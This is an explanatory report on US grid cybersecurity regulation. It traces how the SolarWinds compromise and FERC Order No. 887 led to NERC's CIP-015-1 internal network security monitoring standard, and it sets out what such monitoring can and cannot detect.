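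In a joint paper published in July 2021, *SolarWinds and Related Supply Chain Compromise*, FERC's staff and E-ISAC examined what the attack meant for electricity companies. FERC later cited this paper when describing how the attack worked. The attackers got into the environment where SolarWinds produced its software and added malicious code to legitimate updates, which customers then installed. The code gave the attackers remote access and network privileges, which they used to manipulate the systems that verify users' identities.

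Suppose the hypothetical utility from earlier runs a program like Orion on a server inside its control center's perimeter, and a tampered update arrives. The utility has approved the vendor, so the update comes in by a permitted route. Detection tools at the access point find no match, because nobody has yet identified this attack. An integrity check passes, because the attackers changed the code before the vendor released it. The CIP-010 check for unauthorized changes also finds nothing, because the utility authorized the update.

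The malicious code would then be running on a server that legitimately connects to many other machines and may store passwords for them. If the code used those passwords to log into another server, the traffic would stay inside the perimeter.

CIP-013 could not have prevented the first deliveries of compromised SolarWinds software, because it became enforceable about seven months after the campaign began. A vendor's duty to notify its customers might have helped utilities respond once SolarWinds knew about the attack, but it would not have revealed the attack before then.

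The perimeter could still have limited the damage, because malicious code on a control center server might have been unable to reach the attackers if outbound traffic was denied by default. In January 2022, when FERC proposed requiring internal monitoring, its staff said the attack showed how an intruder could bypass "all network perimeter-based security controls" traditionally used to spot an attack's early phases. That accurately describes how the update got in, but it is less clearly true of what an attacker could do next from a tightly restricted control network.

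### How exposed the utilities were

NERC reported that about a quarter of the electric utilities on the North American grid, roughly 375, had downloaded the compromised SolarWinds software, according to CPO Magazine's *Utility Regulator Says SolarWinds Backdoor Was Downloaded by 1/4 of Electric Utilities*. The download gave the attackers a possible way in, but most of these utilities reported no further activity by them. Most had also kept the malicious code away from sensitive industrial operations.

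On December 22, 2020, NERC told utilities that it knew of no outages or effects on grid reliability from the SolarWinds compromise. It was concerned about Orion in companies' enterprise networks, the business systems outside the control perimeter, according to CyberScoop's *Grid regulator warns utilities of risk of SolarWinds backdoor, asks how exposed*.

SolarWinds was strong evidence that a skilled attacker could enter many networks through a trusted supplier and stay hidden for months, although it did not demonstrate a breach of US grid controls. The utilities' own reports were reassuring, but a company that does not monitor its internal traffic may miss a careful intruder.

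FERC and E-ISAC also warned companies that had never installed Orion. Investigators had found signs of the same attackers on networks without it, so a utility could not rule out an intrusion by checking its list of installed software. Attackers who compromised a supplier could also reach its customers, and there was evidence that they had targeted technology firms for this reason.

Affected companies were advised to remove the attackers' accounts and any known ways back in, then treat every machine that Orion had monitored as compromised and assume that the attackers had left other ways to return. FERC and E-ISAC recommended rebuilding those machines from trusted sources and resetting every password that Orion had used or stored. They also pointed companies to a CISA tool for finding traces of the attackers, as reported in Industrial Cyber's *NERC, FERC highlight need for continued vigilance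 around supply chain compromises*.

For companies in general, FERC and E-ISAC recommended checking that users and programs had only the access they needed, running penetration tests, and reporting incidents to E-ISAC and CISA more quickly. Their paper was guidance and did not change what an auditor could require.

### A voluntary plan and the end of the inquiry

In April 2021, the Biden administration announced a 100-day plan to help electricity companies improve their ability to detect attacks, limit the damage and investigate afterwards. Industrial Cyber called its milestones "aggressive". The plan was voluntary, so it could start at once, whereas CIP-013 had taken four years to go from order to enforceable standard. But companies faced no penalty for declining to take part, and the plan gave NERC's auditors no monitoring requirement to enforce. In May, a bipartisan group of senators introduced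 a bill to encourage utilities to invest in cybersecurity, with grants and technical help for those that FERC did not regulate.

FERC opened a separate proceeding on mandatory monitoring with its January 2022 proposal and left the 2020 inquiry open. It withdrew the inquiry on June 26, 2025, the same day it approved CIP-015-1.

FERC said that it and NERC had since addressed the main issues in other ways. For detecting anomalies, it cited CIP-015-1 and its own 2023 order on internal monitoring. For coordinated attacks, it cited a standard approved in March 2023 that requires utilities with low impact facilities to be able to identify and disable vendors' remote access. It also cited a proposal NERC filed in December 2024 that would require utilities to detect malicious communications to or between sites with low impact systems that outsiders can reach over a routable connection. FERC had not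 yet decided whether to approve it.

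## January 2023: the order to monitor inside the perimeter

On January 19, 2023, FERC issued Order No. 887, which directed NERC to write a standard for monitoring traffic inside utilities' control networks. The order covers every high impact system, plus medium impact systems with external routable connectivity. FERC had proposed a broader rule on January 20, 2022, and received 22 sets of comments. No commenter opposed internal monitoring of high impact systems altogether. Commenters mostly disagreed about which other systems to include and how much detail FERC should prescribe.

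### FERC's argument for a gap

FERC started from a gap in the existing rules, which required monitoring of the perimeter and individual devices but not of the traffic between those devices. Its 2022 proposal cited Ben Miller of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, who had estimated at a FERC conference in September 2021 that 70 percent of the CIP standards dealt with prevention. Monitoring was part of the other 30 percent.

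FERC overstated the gap in its proposal when it wrote that trusted vendors and authorized staff inside the perimeter "are not subject to monitoring under the CIP Reliability Standards". Utilities already had to log these users' logins where the equipment allowed it. The ISO/RTO Council (2022), which represents nine regional grid operators in the United States and Canada, noted that existing requirements to log events and control configuration changes partly covered what FERC wanted, although they applied to individual machines.

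NERC agreed that there was a gap in the standards. In the *Joint Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, NERC and the six regional bodies that help it enforce the standards said utilities could already use internal monitoring to meet some requirements. But other methods were also acceptable, so some utilities did not monitor east-west traffic, which moves between devices inside the perimeter.

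FERC then argued that a threat could already be inside the perimeter. If a server installed a tampered update like the one from SolarWinds, attackers could use that server to install malicious updates on other devices in the network. An employee with administrator rights could copy data, create new accounts and delete the logs of those actions.

FERC also cited the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline company that the CIP standards do not cover. The attackers got in through an old remote-access profile that required only a password and that the company had not meant to leave in use. They hit business computers, and Colonial shut down the pipeline as a precaution. FERC suggested that a company with internal monitoring might avoid such a shutdown by finding and containing the intruder sooner. This is plausible, but Colonial is weaker evidence than SolarWinds for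 monitoring a control network, because the attack hit business systems.

FERC then warned that an unobserved intruder could gain administrator privileges through a software flaw, move between devices, and run unauthorized code such as ransomware. The intruder could also set up a channel for receiving instructions from outside. By the last phase of an attack, the intruder would have had time to take over several devices, steal passwords and map the network, and removing the intruder could take months or years. An intruder who reached the circuit breakers could disconnect power plants or customers and might destabilize the grid. In the final order, FERC added that someone who takes over a control system may be able to do anything an authorized user can, as the attacks in Ukraine had shown.

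Monitoring could help a utility detect an intruder who moves between devices, because the intruder has to send messages over the network to do so. After an attack, recorded traffic can show when the intruder arrived, and therefore which backups are safe to restore. It can also help the utility fix the weakness the intruder used.

From this, FERC concluded that the lack of a monitoring requirement was a gap in the standards. The argument is convincing about what the rules left unwatched but less complete on how much monitoring would help. FERC wrote that "properly placed, configured, and tuned" sensors could detect an intruder early, but the order gives no estimate of how often they do so or what they would cost utilities. California's Department of Water Resources, which operates the State Water Project, had asked FERC to consider whether the requirement would be cost-effective. FERC could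 legally put off the cost question because the order bound only NERC. It therefore certified that the order would have no significant economic effect on small companies, and said it would look at the matter again when NERC filed an actual standard.

FERC could also show that internal monitoring was already an accepted practice. In May 2021, President Biden had ordered federal agencies to get better at seeing threats on their networks and to move toward zero trust. CISA and NIST had recommended that organizations study the normal traffic on their control networks and watch for malicious activity. NERC itself had published a guide in 2021 on how to install network sensors inside a perimeter without violating the CIP standards.

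Some utilities installed internal monitoring before a rule required it. Consumers, the Michigan utility that before Order No. 706 had asked FERC to favor perimeter protection, told FERC in 2022 that it had already done so for most of its high and medium impact systems within a perimeter.

### The three security objectives

FERC gave NERC three objectives and left the drafters to write requirements that would meet them. All three changed at least slightly between the proposal and the order:

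| Objective | Proposal, January 2022 | Order, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Develop a baseline by analyzing expected network traffic and data flows for security purposes | Develop a baseline by analyzing network traffic and data flows for security purposes |
| Detection | Monitor for and detect unauthorized activity, connections, devices and software | The same, plus unauthorized network communication protocols, with awareness of the protocols that industrial control systems use |
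| Identifying anomalies | Log traffic and capture packets; keep enough records for an investigation; make it harder for an attacker to remove evidence from compromised devices | Identify anomalous activity "to a high level of confidence" by any method that logs traffic, keeps data detailed enough to support an investigation, and protects that data from an attacker who wants to remove evidence |

In the running example, suppose the monitoring system raises an alert because a control center server has contacted the password server for the first time. An analyst then has to find out whether an intruder or a technician was responsible. The analyst can use the logs to see what the two machines sent each other and what happened in the minutes before. If an intruder has erased the control center server's records, the analyst needs a copy that the intruder could not reach. FERC did not define "a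 high level of confidence" with a number, such as a maximum rate of false alarms.

The addition about industrial protocols followed a comment from Tim Conway, who wrote under his own name. He argued that sensors would be useful only if they could interpret the protocols of industrial control systems. A general-purpose sensor might record that a server sent a relay a DNP3 message. A sensor that can interpret DNP3 could also show whether the message was a request for a reading or a command to open a circuit breaker.

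Electricity Canada, a trade association, wanted FERC to replace "software" with "network communication protocols" in the detection objective. FERC kept software and added protocols.

The change on packet capture mattered more in practice. Packet capture records the messages themselves, which gives investigators much more to work with than a list of connections. The ISO/RTO Council warned that capturing all the traffic between machines in a large network would produce many false alarms, which could hide real attacks. It said large operators might do better with tools that learn normal patterns and log only exceptions. FERC responded by making packet capture one acceptable method among others. This gave utilities flexibility, but those that log only exceptions may have no record of a careful intruder whose traffic seemed normal at the time.

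Two other comments concerned what happens after an alert. NERC asked whether the standard should require utilities to act on suspicious activity as well as monitor for it. It cautioned that an immediate response is not always best for reliability, since grid operators may need the affected system to keep running. Microsoft wanted a separate objective requiring trained staff and procedures for using the monitoring results. FERC replied that utilities would need adequate staff and training to meet the three objectives anyway, so it did not list them separately. None of the objectives requires a utility to block an intruder or remove one from the network.

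### Objections that FERC rejected

ITC, a transmission company, made the broadest case against the proposal. It said that, like many other utilities, it already used a "hub-and-spoke" design, with many small perimeters that each contain a few devices close together. It argued that traffic inside each perimeter was light and fixed, so monitoring it would cost a lot and reveal little. ITC thought preventing breaches of the perimeter was still the most effective approach overall.

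FERC answered that network design does not replace the ability to see what happens on the network. It also said ITC had not explained why monitoring would bring so little benefit.

Small networks limit how far an intruder can move before reaching another access point, which supports ITC's position. But a new connection should also be easy to notice in a network with only a few regular connections. ITC's argument about cost was better, because a company with hundreds of small perimeters might need equipment at each one.

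As an alternative, ITC suggested application allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. FERC replied that allowlisting protects individual devices and does not monitor network traffic, so a utility could use it alongside network monitoring. Allowlisting might stop an intruder from running unfamiliar malware on a console. It would be less useful against malicious code inside an approved update, or against an intruder who used approved software, as some of the attackers in Ukraine may have done when they opened breakers.

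ITC also called the proposal an "overly aggressive" use of zero trust. FERC said monitoring was only one of many parts of a zero trust design. The order did not require the others, such as checking each request for access.

The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that sells electricity in the Pacific Northwest, wanted FERC to start with high impact systems only. It supported internal monitoring but said that changes to industrial control systems take a lot of time and resources. FERC excluded only some medium impact systems, which it thought would address this concern.

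Five trade associations, including the Edison Electric Institute and the American Public Power Association, asked FERC to hold a forum and to gather more information before it ordered anything. They also proposed limiting the rule to high impact systems and to medium impact systems at control centers. ITC favored a similar limit, arguing that control centers have more outside connections for an attacker to exploit and that their existing perimeter monitoring would make internal monitoring easier and cheaper to add.

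FERC declined to hold a forum because it thought the written comments were enough to act on. It also found the control-center limit too narrow, since medium impact systems elsewhere could affect grid reliability.

Rejecting that limit meant that the utility in the running example would have to watch traffic between the substation's medium impact relays, even though R1.5 of CIP-005 did not require it to look for malicious messages at the substation's entrance.

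### The objection that changed the scope

FERC had originally proposed to cover all medium impact systems. Idaho Power warned that this could make some of them less secure. Monitoring data from an isolated substation is of limited use if nobody elsewhere can see it, so a utility might add a routable connection to send the data to its security staff. That connection could give attackers a new way in.

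Idaho Power asked FERC to limit the rule to systems that already had external routable connectivity. BPA supported the same limit for medium impact systems if FERC insisted on including any. Commenters also pointed to the large number of medium impact systems without such connections, the shortage of qualified staff and the likely delays in obtaining equipment.

FERC accepted the limit for medium impact systems. The final scope was:

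- **High impact systems:** all of them, with or without external routable connectivity.
- **Medium impact systems:** only those with external routable connectivity, whether at a control center, a substation or a power plant.
- **Low impact systems:** none for the time being.

*Item E-1*, FERC's news release on the decision, described the covered medium impact systems as those "with high-speed internet connections". This is simpler than NERC's definition but could mislead, because the outside connection could be a utility's private line with no link to the public internet.

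FERC had two reasons for the new limit. Systems without outside connections are less exposed to remote attack, and monitoring generally works best when data can travel to a central team in real time. However, FERC had justified monitoring largely by the threat from insiders and compromised suppliers, who don't need a live connection from outside. A technician could bring a tampered update into an isolated substation on a laptop. FERC acknowledged in a footnote that medium impact systems without outside connections were still vulnerable to both threats. The limit is therefore better understood as a judgment about priorities and cost than as a finding that these systems were safe.

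Idaho Power had wanted FERC to apply the limit to high impact systems, but FERC did not. A utility with an isolated high impact system could still have a reason to connect it to the outside. Idaho Power thought most high impact systems probably had such connections already.

### What FERC left to the drafters

The North American Generator Forum (NAGF), a group for companies that run power plants, supported the proposal but worried that utilities might divide their networks into fewer segments if they had to buy and maintain monitoring equipment for each one. The trade associations raised a similar concern.

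FERC did not dispute this. It called the problem a specific technical concern and told the industry to raise it while NERC was drafting the standard. But the problem was more than technical, because a badly written requirement could give utilities a reason to weaken one defense to afford another. ITC had also warned that monitoring could congest networks and slow the response of grid operators, who have to react quickly to changes in the system. FERC left that concern to the drafting or implementation stage.

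The meaning of "baseline" was also unclear. The trade associations said it could mean anything from learning to tell false alarms from real attacks to mapping every packet between every device. The mapping would cost far more. Electricity Canada thought there might be ways to analyze traffic without a baseline. FERC kept the baseline objective but did not say how detailed a baseline had to be.

NERC also identified a difficulty in how utilities group their equipment. One utility may treat all the critical devices at a control center as a single BES Cyber System, while another treats each device as its own system. Applying a control once to a group is simpler than applying it to each device separately, so the same requirement could mean very different amounts of work for similar networks.

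FERC was also unclear about where the monitored zone ended. Its 2022 proposal several times equated the trust zone with the electronic security perimeter. The 2023 order called the perimeter an example of a trust zone and said the relevant zone was the "CIP-networked environment", but did not define that environment's borders. NERC had assumed in its comments that monitoring would take place inside the perimeter. The order gave some support to that reading by describing east-west traffic as traffic that "remains within the network perimeter".

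### The deadline and the study

Because the subject was complex, NERC asked FERC not to set a deadline. The ISO/RTO Council expected the drafting to take one to two years. FERC gave NERC 15 months from the day the order took effect, April 10, 2023, to file a standard. That set the deadline in July 2024. FERC reasoned that it had already removed most of the complexity by leaving out low impact systems and the less connected medium impact ones.

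The 15 months covered only the writing of the standard. FERC let NERC propose how long utilities would then have to comply, provided NERC explained its choice. Commenters had suggested periods from two to ten years, depending on which systems the rule covered. Microsoft thought utilities would need at least two years because of budget cycles and because they would have to install equipment during planned shutdowns, which happen every 12 to 18 months. BPA and a Midwestern standards review group said high and medium impact systems would need at least three to five years. The Midwestern group warned that a rush of orders could raise prices and cause shortages, but gave no specific cost estimates.

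The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine praised FERC's measured approach in *FERC Directs NERC to Study Bulk Electric System's Internal Cybersecurity Gaps*, but said some might see the overall timetable as "unnecessarily protracted".

FERC ordered a study of the systems it had left out. Security vendors had urged it to include low impact systems immediately. The OT Coalition, an industry group for the cybersecurity of industrial control systems, said it would be "inexcusable" to ignore the risk that attackers could use low impact systems to reach others. It proposed phasing in the requirements over about five years, starting with the larger companies. The vendors stood to gain from a wider mandate, but FERC agreed with them that the risks within low impact systems were similar to those within higher impact ones.

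NERC and most of the utilities that commented on the point said an immediate extension was impractical. Low impact systems far outnumber the others, use more varied equipment and are often in remote places with limited bandwidth. NAGF and Consumers added that work on them could take staff away from more important systems. FERC accepted these arguments for now, partly because it thought the requirement would be hard to audit. But it said it might eventually need to extend monitoring to all medium impact systems and at least some low impact ones.

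FERC told NERC to count the locations with systems the new rule didn't cover, and to sort the low impact sites by type and by whether they had external routable connectivity. NERC then had to assess the risk of leaving these systems unmonitored, identify the obstacles to monitoring them, and consider other ways to reduce the risk. About 1,700 US utilities were on the register of companies that might have to supply information. The study was due in January 2024, six months before the standard, and NERC used it to recommend against expanding the requirements too quickly, according to RTO Insider's *RM22-3*.

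## 2023 to 2025: writing the monitoring standard

NERC's drafters lost two votes before the industry accepted a monitoring standard. Their first draft received 15.42 percent approval in January 2024. The version that passed in April covered fewer systems and let each utility decide where to monitor and what counts as an anomaly.

### From CIP-007 to a new standard

The drafters first planned to add internal monitoring to CIP-007, the standard that already required utilities to log events on individual devices. They posted this revision, CIP-007-X, for comment on December 14, 2023, eight months after FERC's order took effect. The draft covered systems inside the perimeter and also EACMS and PACS outside it. In the running example, the utility might have had to monitor traffic to and from its password server and the computer that controls its badge readers.

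Comments on the draft's scope centered on these outside systems, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) on CIP-007-X. Commenters also objected to subjective wording, including the phrase "100 percent coverage is not required". The word "baseline" caused confusion because CIP-010 already used it for the software on a device.

The drafters met in person from January 30 to February 1, 2024, and voted to write a separate standard, CIP-015-1. They also decided unanimously that "the record does not support" covering EACMS and PACS outside the perimeter, though those inside it remained covered. They did not explain in their summary reply what evidence was missing. The exclusion reduced the cost to industry, but FERC later found the scope too narrow.

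The drafters were short of time because FERC's deadline was July 9, 2024, and each further comment period would normally last 45 days. NERC's Standards Committee had already cut this to 20 days for the project. In February 2024, it agreed to allow as few as 10 days, as staff and the drafting team's leaders had recommended in NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM)* (2024).

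Approval required a weighted two-thirds majority. The project went through four ballots, with dates from NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM)*, the project's web page:

| Ballot closed | Draft | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| January 17, 2024 | CIP-007-X | 15.42% |
| March 18, 2024 | CIP-015-1, first draft | 48.52% |
| April 17, 2024 | CIP-015-1, second draft | 76.78% |
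| April 30, 2024 | CIP-015-1, final draft | 76.57% |

The March figure comes from *CIP-015*, a blog post by the consulting firm Ampere Industrial Security, and the others come from NERC. NERC's *Standards, Compliance, and Enforcement Bulletin* (2024) gives the April 17 result, with a quorum of 90.63 percent. For the final ballot, NERC reported a quorum of 93.36 percent, above the required 75 percent.

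NERC used the same ballot pool throughout, so a change in voters does not explain the rise in approval. The narrower scope probably helped between January and March because it addressed a major complaint. Before the April vote, the drafters reworded R1 and added a note limiting the data that utilities had to keep. They also restored generator owners, whom they had mistakenly left out of the previous draft. NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring Meeting Notes* (2024) also mention "heavy outreach" to the industry. The results do not show which of these factors won the most votes.

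Some opposition remained in the final ballot. Two rate-regulated companies in Ontario voted, and both voted no, according to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standards* (2024) from IESO, the province's grid operator.

### Collect, detect and evaluate

Under Requirement R1 of NERC's *CIP-015-1*, each utility must carry out "one or more documented process(es)" for monitoring networks inside its perimeters. The requirement covers the high and medium impact systems that FERC specified in Order No. 887. The standard exempts communication links between perimeters, so in the running example it does not cover the line from the control center to the substation.

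R1 has three parts. Under Part 1.1, a utility must "implement, using a risk-based rationale, network data feed(s)" to monitor connections, devices and network communications. A data feed might be a copy of network traffic that a switch sends to a monitoring server. The utility decides where its sensors go and documents how it chose. The drafters also wanted to let utilities gather information from the devices themselves, but said utilities must collect at least some network data.

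In February 2024, the first draft of this part of NERC's *CIP-015-1* (2024) required utilities to "identify network data collection locations and methods". In April, the drafters replaced "identify" with "implement", which made it clearer that the feeds had to be running. They also dropped "locations" because commenters said readers could take it to mean geographic sites.

Under Part 1.2, the utility must have at least one method to "detect anomalous network activity" using its feeds. The drafters considered adding a definition of "anomalous" to NERC's glossary, but instead pointed to the Merriam-Webster dictionary, whose first definition is "inconsistent with or deviating from what is usual, normal, or expected". Each utility therefore judges what is normal on its own network and how large a deviation must be to count as anomalous. The drafters did not intend utilities to rely only on tools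 that recognize known attacks, but R1 does not explicitly prohibit this.

Part 1.3 requires the utility to evaluate any anomalies it detects "to determine further action(s)". An analyst might trace a new connection to a technician's scheduled work, or refer it to the incident response team under CIP-008. The final text does not require utilities to block an intruder. In *Internal Network Security Monitoring*, Georgoulis describes the aim as providing "a detective control". He is an analyst at Texas RE, a regional body that helps NERC enforce the standards.

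The drafters also changed the opening of R1. The February draft required monitoring that would "increase the probability of detecting" anomalous or unauthorized activity. NERC's April redline, *CIP-015-1* (2024), has the wording that passed, which requires a utility "to provide methods for detecting and evaluating" anomalous activity. The standard's purpose statement still refers to a higher probability of detection, but auditors enforce the requirements. They can check that a method exists much more easily than they can measure a probability, but a utility may be able to comply with a method that works poorly.

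### Evidence, retention and protection

For R1, a utility must show an auditor its written processes and some evidence that it has carried them out. The measures list examples of acceptable evidence:

| Requirement | What the utility must do | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| R1, Part 1.1 | Collect data from feeds selected by risk | Description of the feeds, with the reasons for selecting them |
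| R1, Part 1.2 | Detect anomalous activity | Records of detected anomalies, monitoring system settings, a traffic baseline, or a description of other methods |
| R1, Part 1.3 | Evaluate the anomalies | Evaluation methods, actions taken, or an escalation process |
| R2 | Retain data about anomalies | Retention procedure, system settings, or reports showing how long the system keeps data |
| R3 | Protect monitoring data | Description of how the utility prevents unauthorized deletion or changes |

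R2 requires the utility to keep data about activity it considers anomalous "at a minimum until the action is complete", meaning the action that follows from its evaluation of that activity. R2 does not set a fixed number of days or require the utility to keep any other traffic data.

An earlier version of R2's note excused utilities only from keeping "detailed" data unrelated to an anomaly, such as full packet captures. A reader could have inferred that utilities still had to keep summaries of that data. The drafters deleted "detailed" in the final draft to make clear that utilities did not have to keep any data unrelated to an anomaly.

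This could make a slow attack, like the one in Ukraine in 2015, harder to investigate. If a utility judges an intruder's early activity to be normal and deletes the data, its investigators may not be able to tell when the intruder arrived or which backups are safe to restore.

A separate rule requires a utility to keep evidence of compliance for three calendar years. If an auditor finds a violation, the utility must keep the related records for that period or until it has fixed the problem and obtained approval of the fix, whichever is longer. When more than three years have passed since the last audit, the auditor can ask for other evidence covering the whole period. A utility could therefore have to keep a three-year-old description of its monitoring even though it can delete records of ordinary traffic from last week.

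R3 requires the utility to protect its monitoring data against "unauthorized deletion or modification". The drafters were concerned that intruders might erase signs of their activity. When the standard reached FERC, one commenter, OpenPolicy, wanted it to require strong encryption for the logs. FERC declined, but said that utilities could adopt such measures voluntarily and that OpenPolicy could raise the idea in NERC's drafting process.

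The monitoring system itself must meet more of the CIP standards if the utility classifies it as an EACMS. NERC's drafters decided not to make that classification automatic. They argued that internal monitoring is a poor way to track logins, because it can't accurately detect whether a login succeeded when the connection is encrypted. Some utilities may therefore have to protect only the sensitive information in the monitoring system.

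### How the text compares with Order No. 887

FERC's first objective was a baseline of network traffic, but CIP-015-1 does not explicitly require one. The CIP-007 draft used the word "baseline" in a requirement. After the January comments, the drafters moved it to the measures, where a baseline is one of several kinds of evidence for Part 1.2. They wanted to avoid confusion with CIP-010 and leave room for new technology.

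The drafters still expected utilities to have a baseline. NERC's April 2024 *Consideration of Comments* on the second draft describes a system that "continuously compares incoming traffic to its established baseline". Many utilities will probably build one, since it is hard to recognize abnormal traffic without some record of normal traffic. But the requirement does not call for a baseline, so an auditor could not cite a utility simply for lacking one.

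FERC's second objective was for utilities to detect unauthorized activity, connections, devices and software. R1 covers connections, devices and communications, but it omits software and refers to "anomalous" rather than "unauthorized" activity. A technician's emergency repair may be anomalous but authorized, and an intruder with an administrator's password may take unauthorized actions that look normal.

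FERC's third objective was to identify anomalies "to a high level of confidence", using logs, retained data and protection against tampering. R2 and R3 cover retention and protection, but the requirements omit the phrase about confidence. R2 applies only to data about activity the utility has already judged anomalous, so an investigator might not have enough data after a missed intrusion. When FERC found that the standard did not fully meet its order, it focused on which systems the standard covered, not on these differences.

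### An audit of one control center

The hypothetical utility's control center network has two switches. The main switch connects the operators' consoles to the servers, and the servers to the access point. The second switch carries traffic between the servers. The utility installs one sensor, on the main switch.

At its audit, the utility presents:

- a network diagram showing the sensor, with a written rationale that the main switch carries every operator command and all traffic to the substations
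- the monitoring system's settings and a baseline of normal traffic
- an alert from a console that contacted a server for the first time, with an analyst's note that a technician had just replaced the console
- a procedure for passing suspicious alerts to the incident response team
- settings that keep data about each alert until an analyst closes the case, and a list of the two administrators who can delete it

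This gives the auditor evidence for every part of R1 to R3.

An intruder then uses the contractor's stolen password to log into a console and connect to a server. The sensor records the connection but raises no alert, because consoles connect to that server all day. The intruder steals an administrator's password from the server and uses it to take over another server. This traffic passes only through the second switch, where the utility has no sensor.

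The utility would probably still comply with the text of R1. An auditor could argue that the rationale was poor, since an intruder who controls one server is likely to try the others. But R1 sets no minimum coverage, and its violation severity levels cover a missing feed, detection method or evaluation method, but not specifically a badly placed sensor.

The drafters thought a utility's rationale should explain why it had left some networks unmonitored. In February 2024, they said they had added guidance on documenting the reasons for "selecting or excluding" monitoring locations to the measure. The final measure mentions only how the utility selected its feeds, so an auditor who receives documents about the main switch may not realize there is a second one to ask about.

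A utility could reduce this risk with a "collection management framework", an inventory of the data it collects and where that data comes from, though the standard does not require one. *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, published by MRO, another regional enforcement body, suggests this approach. Robert Lee of Dragos presented it at MRO's 2018 security conference. In the example, the inventory would list the second switch with no data feed beside it.

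### Why the drafters left these choices to utilities

The drafters argued that a "one-size-fits-all" rule might not suit every network, now or in the future. A rule that named a particular type of sensor could soon be out of date. Many commenters had asked for flexibility, and FERC had ordered "forward-looking, objective-based" requirements.

The drafters called continuous monitoring the goal of the standard but did not require it. They did not want a utility to face a possible violation when monitoring equipment failed, or when the utility needed to turn it off during maintenance at a power plant or substation. However, R1 sets no limit on how long such an interruption can last.

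Flexibility can also leave utilities unsure which choices an auditor will accept. In response to the complaints about subjective wording, the drafters removed "100 percent coverage is not required" and referred to network security risks. The next draft changed that reference to "risk-based rationale", a phrase that a utility and an auditor could still interpret differently.

A more serious objection is that the utility deciding how much to monitor also pays for the sensors. FERC had rejected ITC's argument that its many small perimeters were not worth monitoring, but a utility could now use similar reasoning in its rationale for leaving some networks without sensors.

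Giving utilities some discretion makes sense, since a network of three relays may not need the same monitoring equipment as a large control center. But the drafters could have required each utility to list every network segment inside its perimeters and justify any it did not monitor. This would have preserved utilities' flexibility while giving auditors a complete list to check.

### Approval and compliance dates

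NERC's board adopted CIP-015-1 on May 9, 2024, and NERC filed it with FERC on June 24, about two weeks before the deadline. FERC proposed to approve it in September. No commenter opposed approval, and FERC approved the standard on June 26, 2025.

FERC estimated that the standard would affect 714 companies, about 400 of them small. CIP-015-1 has no lighter requirements for small companies, but they can share compliance work by registering jointly with others.

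Under NERC's *Implementation Plan*, the standard takes effect on the first day of the first calendar quarter that falls at least 36 months after FERC's order takes effect. Nozomi Networks' *Preparing for NERC CIP-015-1*, from a company that sells network monitoring products, gives September 2, 2025 as the date that starts this period. The compliance dates are therefore:

- **October 1, 2028:** control centers and backup control centers with high impact systems or covered medium impact systems.
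- **October 1, 2030:** medium impact systems with external routable connectivity at other sites, such as substations and power plants.

In the running example, the utility has to monitor its control center two years before its substation. NERC put control centers first because they pose the greatest risk to reliability. It justified the initial 36 months by citing the small number of vendors, possible supply problems, and the time needed to install and adjust the equipment. The other sites get more time because they are far apart and have varied equipment, and some power plants may have to wait for a scheduled shutdown.

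NERC had proposed the same 36- and 60-month periods with the CIP-007 draft, so later changes to the standard did not alter the timetable. In July 2026, Texas RE was still explaining the three parts of R1 to utilities in Georgoulis's *Ask Texas RE* presentation (2026). The substation rules will start to apply more than seven and a half years after FERC ordered the standard.

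## What internal monitoring detects and what it misses

Internal monitoring can reveal an intruder who changes a network's traffic, for example by scanning for other devices or sending a controller an unusual command. It can easily miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and acts much like an employee. In two recent cases, at a small Massachusetts utility and at several Polish energy sites, the first warning did not come from network monitoring.

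### From copied traffic to an alert

FERC cites a NIST estimate that more than 75 percent of network traffic now moves between machines inside a network. The estimate covers company networks in general, so the share on a control network may differ.

To monitor this traffic, a utility needs a copy of it. The utility can configure a switch to copy messages to a spare port, or install a *tap*, a device that copies whatever passes along a cable.

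Software then turns the copied messages into records. The simplest is a *flow record*, which summarizes one exchange between two devices: their addresses, the time, the protocol and the amount of data. Software that can decode industrial protocols also records the commands.

Next, the software learns a baseline. In the running example, it might find over several weeks that the control center's server reads the substation's relays every few seconds and that an engineer's laptop connects to them about once a month.

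Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) distinguishes two ways the software can then raise alerts. Signature detection looks for the patterns of known attacks, so it tends to miss new ones. Anomaly detection treats anything unusual as suspect, so it can catch new attacks but also flags harmless changes. Researchers were already suggesting a combination of the two in 1988.

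Netresec's *OT Networks Still Need Monitoring*, from a company that teaches network forensics, lists alerts that would be useful on an industrial network:

- a device that scans the network for other devices
- any contact with a decoy machine that normal operations never use
- an unexpected device that uses an industrial protocol's port, such as port 20000 for DNP3
- a command that stops or reprograms a controller outside a planned maintenance period
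- two devices that communicate for the first time

An analyst then has to investigate. If the engineer's laptop connects to a relay at 2 a.m., the analyst can check the maintenance schedule, call the engineer, and read the recorded messages to see whether the laptop changed any settings.

A large utility needs a lot of equipment and staff for internal monitoring. Dominion Energy, which serves nearly five million customers, installed more than 450 sensors across three states to cover about 16,000 devices, according to Dragos (2025), which supplied the sensors. Dominion also set up a dedicated security operations center and a specialist team.

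### Why control networks suit a baseline

On a control network, the same servers request the same readings from the same devices all day. Unusual traffic is common on an office network, because people visit new websites, install programs and share files with new colleagues. Netresec says industrial traffic is more predictable than office traffic and often modest in volume, and that most industrial protocols are unencrypted. A sensor at a substation with a dozen relays may have only a few dozen regular connections to learn.

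The pattern of network traffic still changes when technicians replace equipment or when operators send many unusual commands after a storm. Anomaly detection may therefore produce the most false alarms when the utility's staff are busiest.

### Where a baseline fails

**Encryption** hides the content of messages. A sensor can still record when two machines exchanged data and how much, but it may be unable to tell a routine remote session from one in which an intruder copies files. This problem affects administrators' remote access tools more than industrial protocols.

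Messages on a serial link do not pass through a network switch, so a sensor on the switch cannot copy them. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, grid operators in the country typically require a serial link between their control systems and a wind farm's substation. The link makes it harder for an intruder at the wind farm to reach the grid operator's network, but a utility would need separate equipment to monitor the messages on it.

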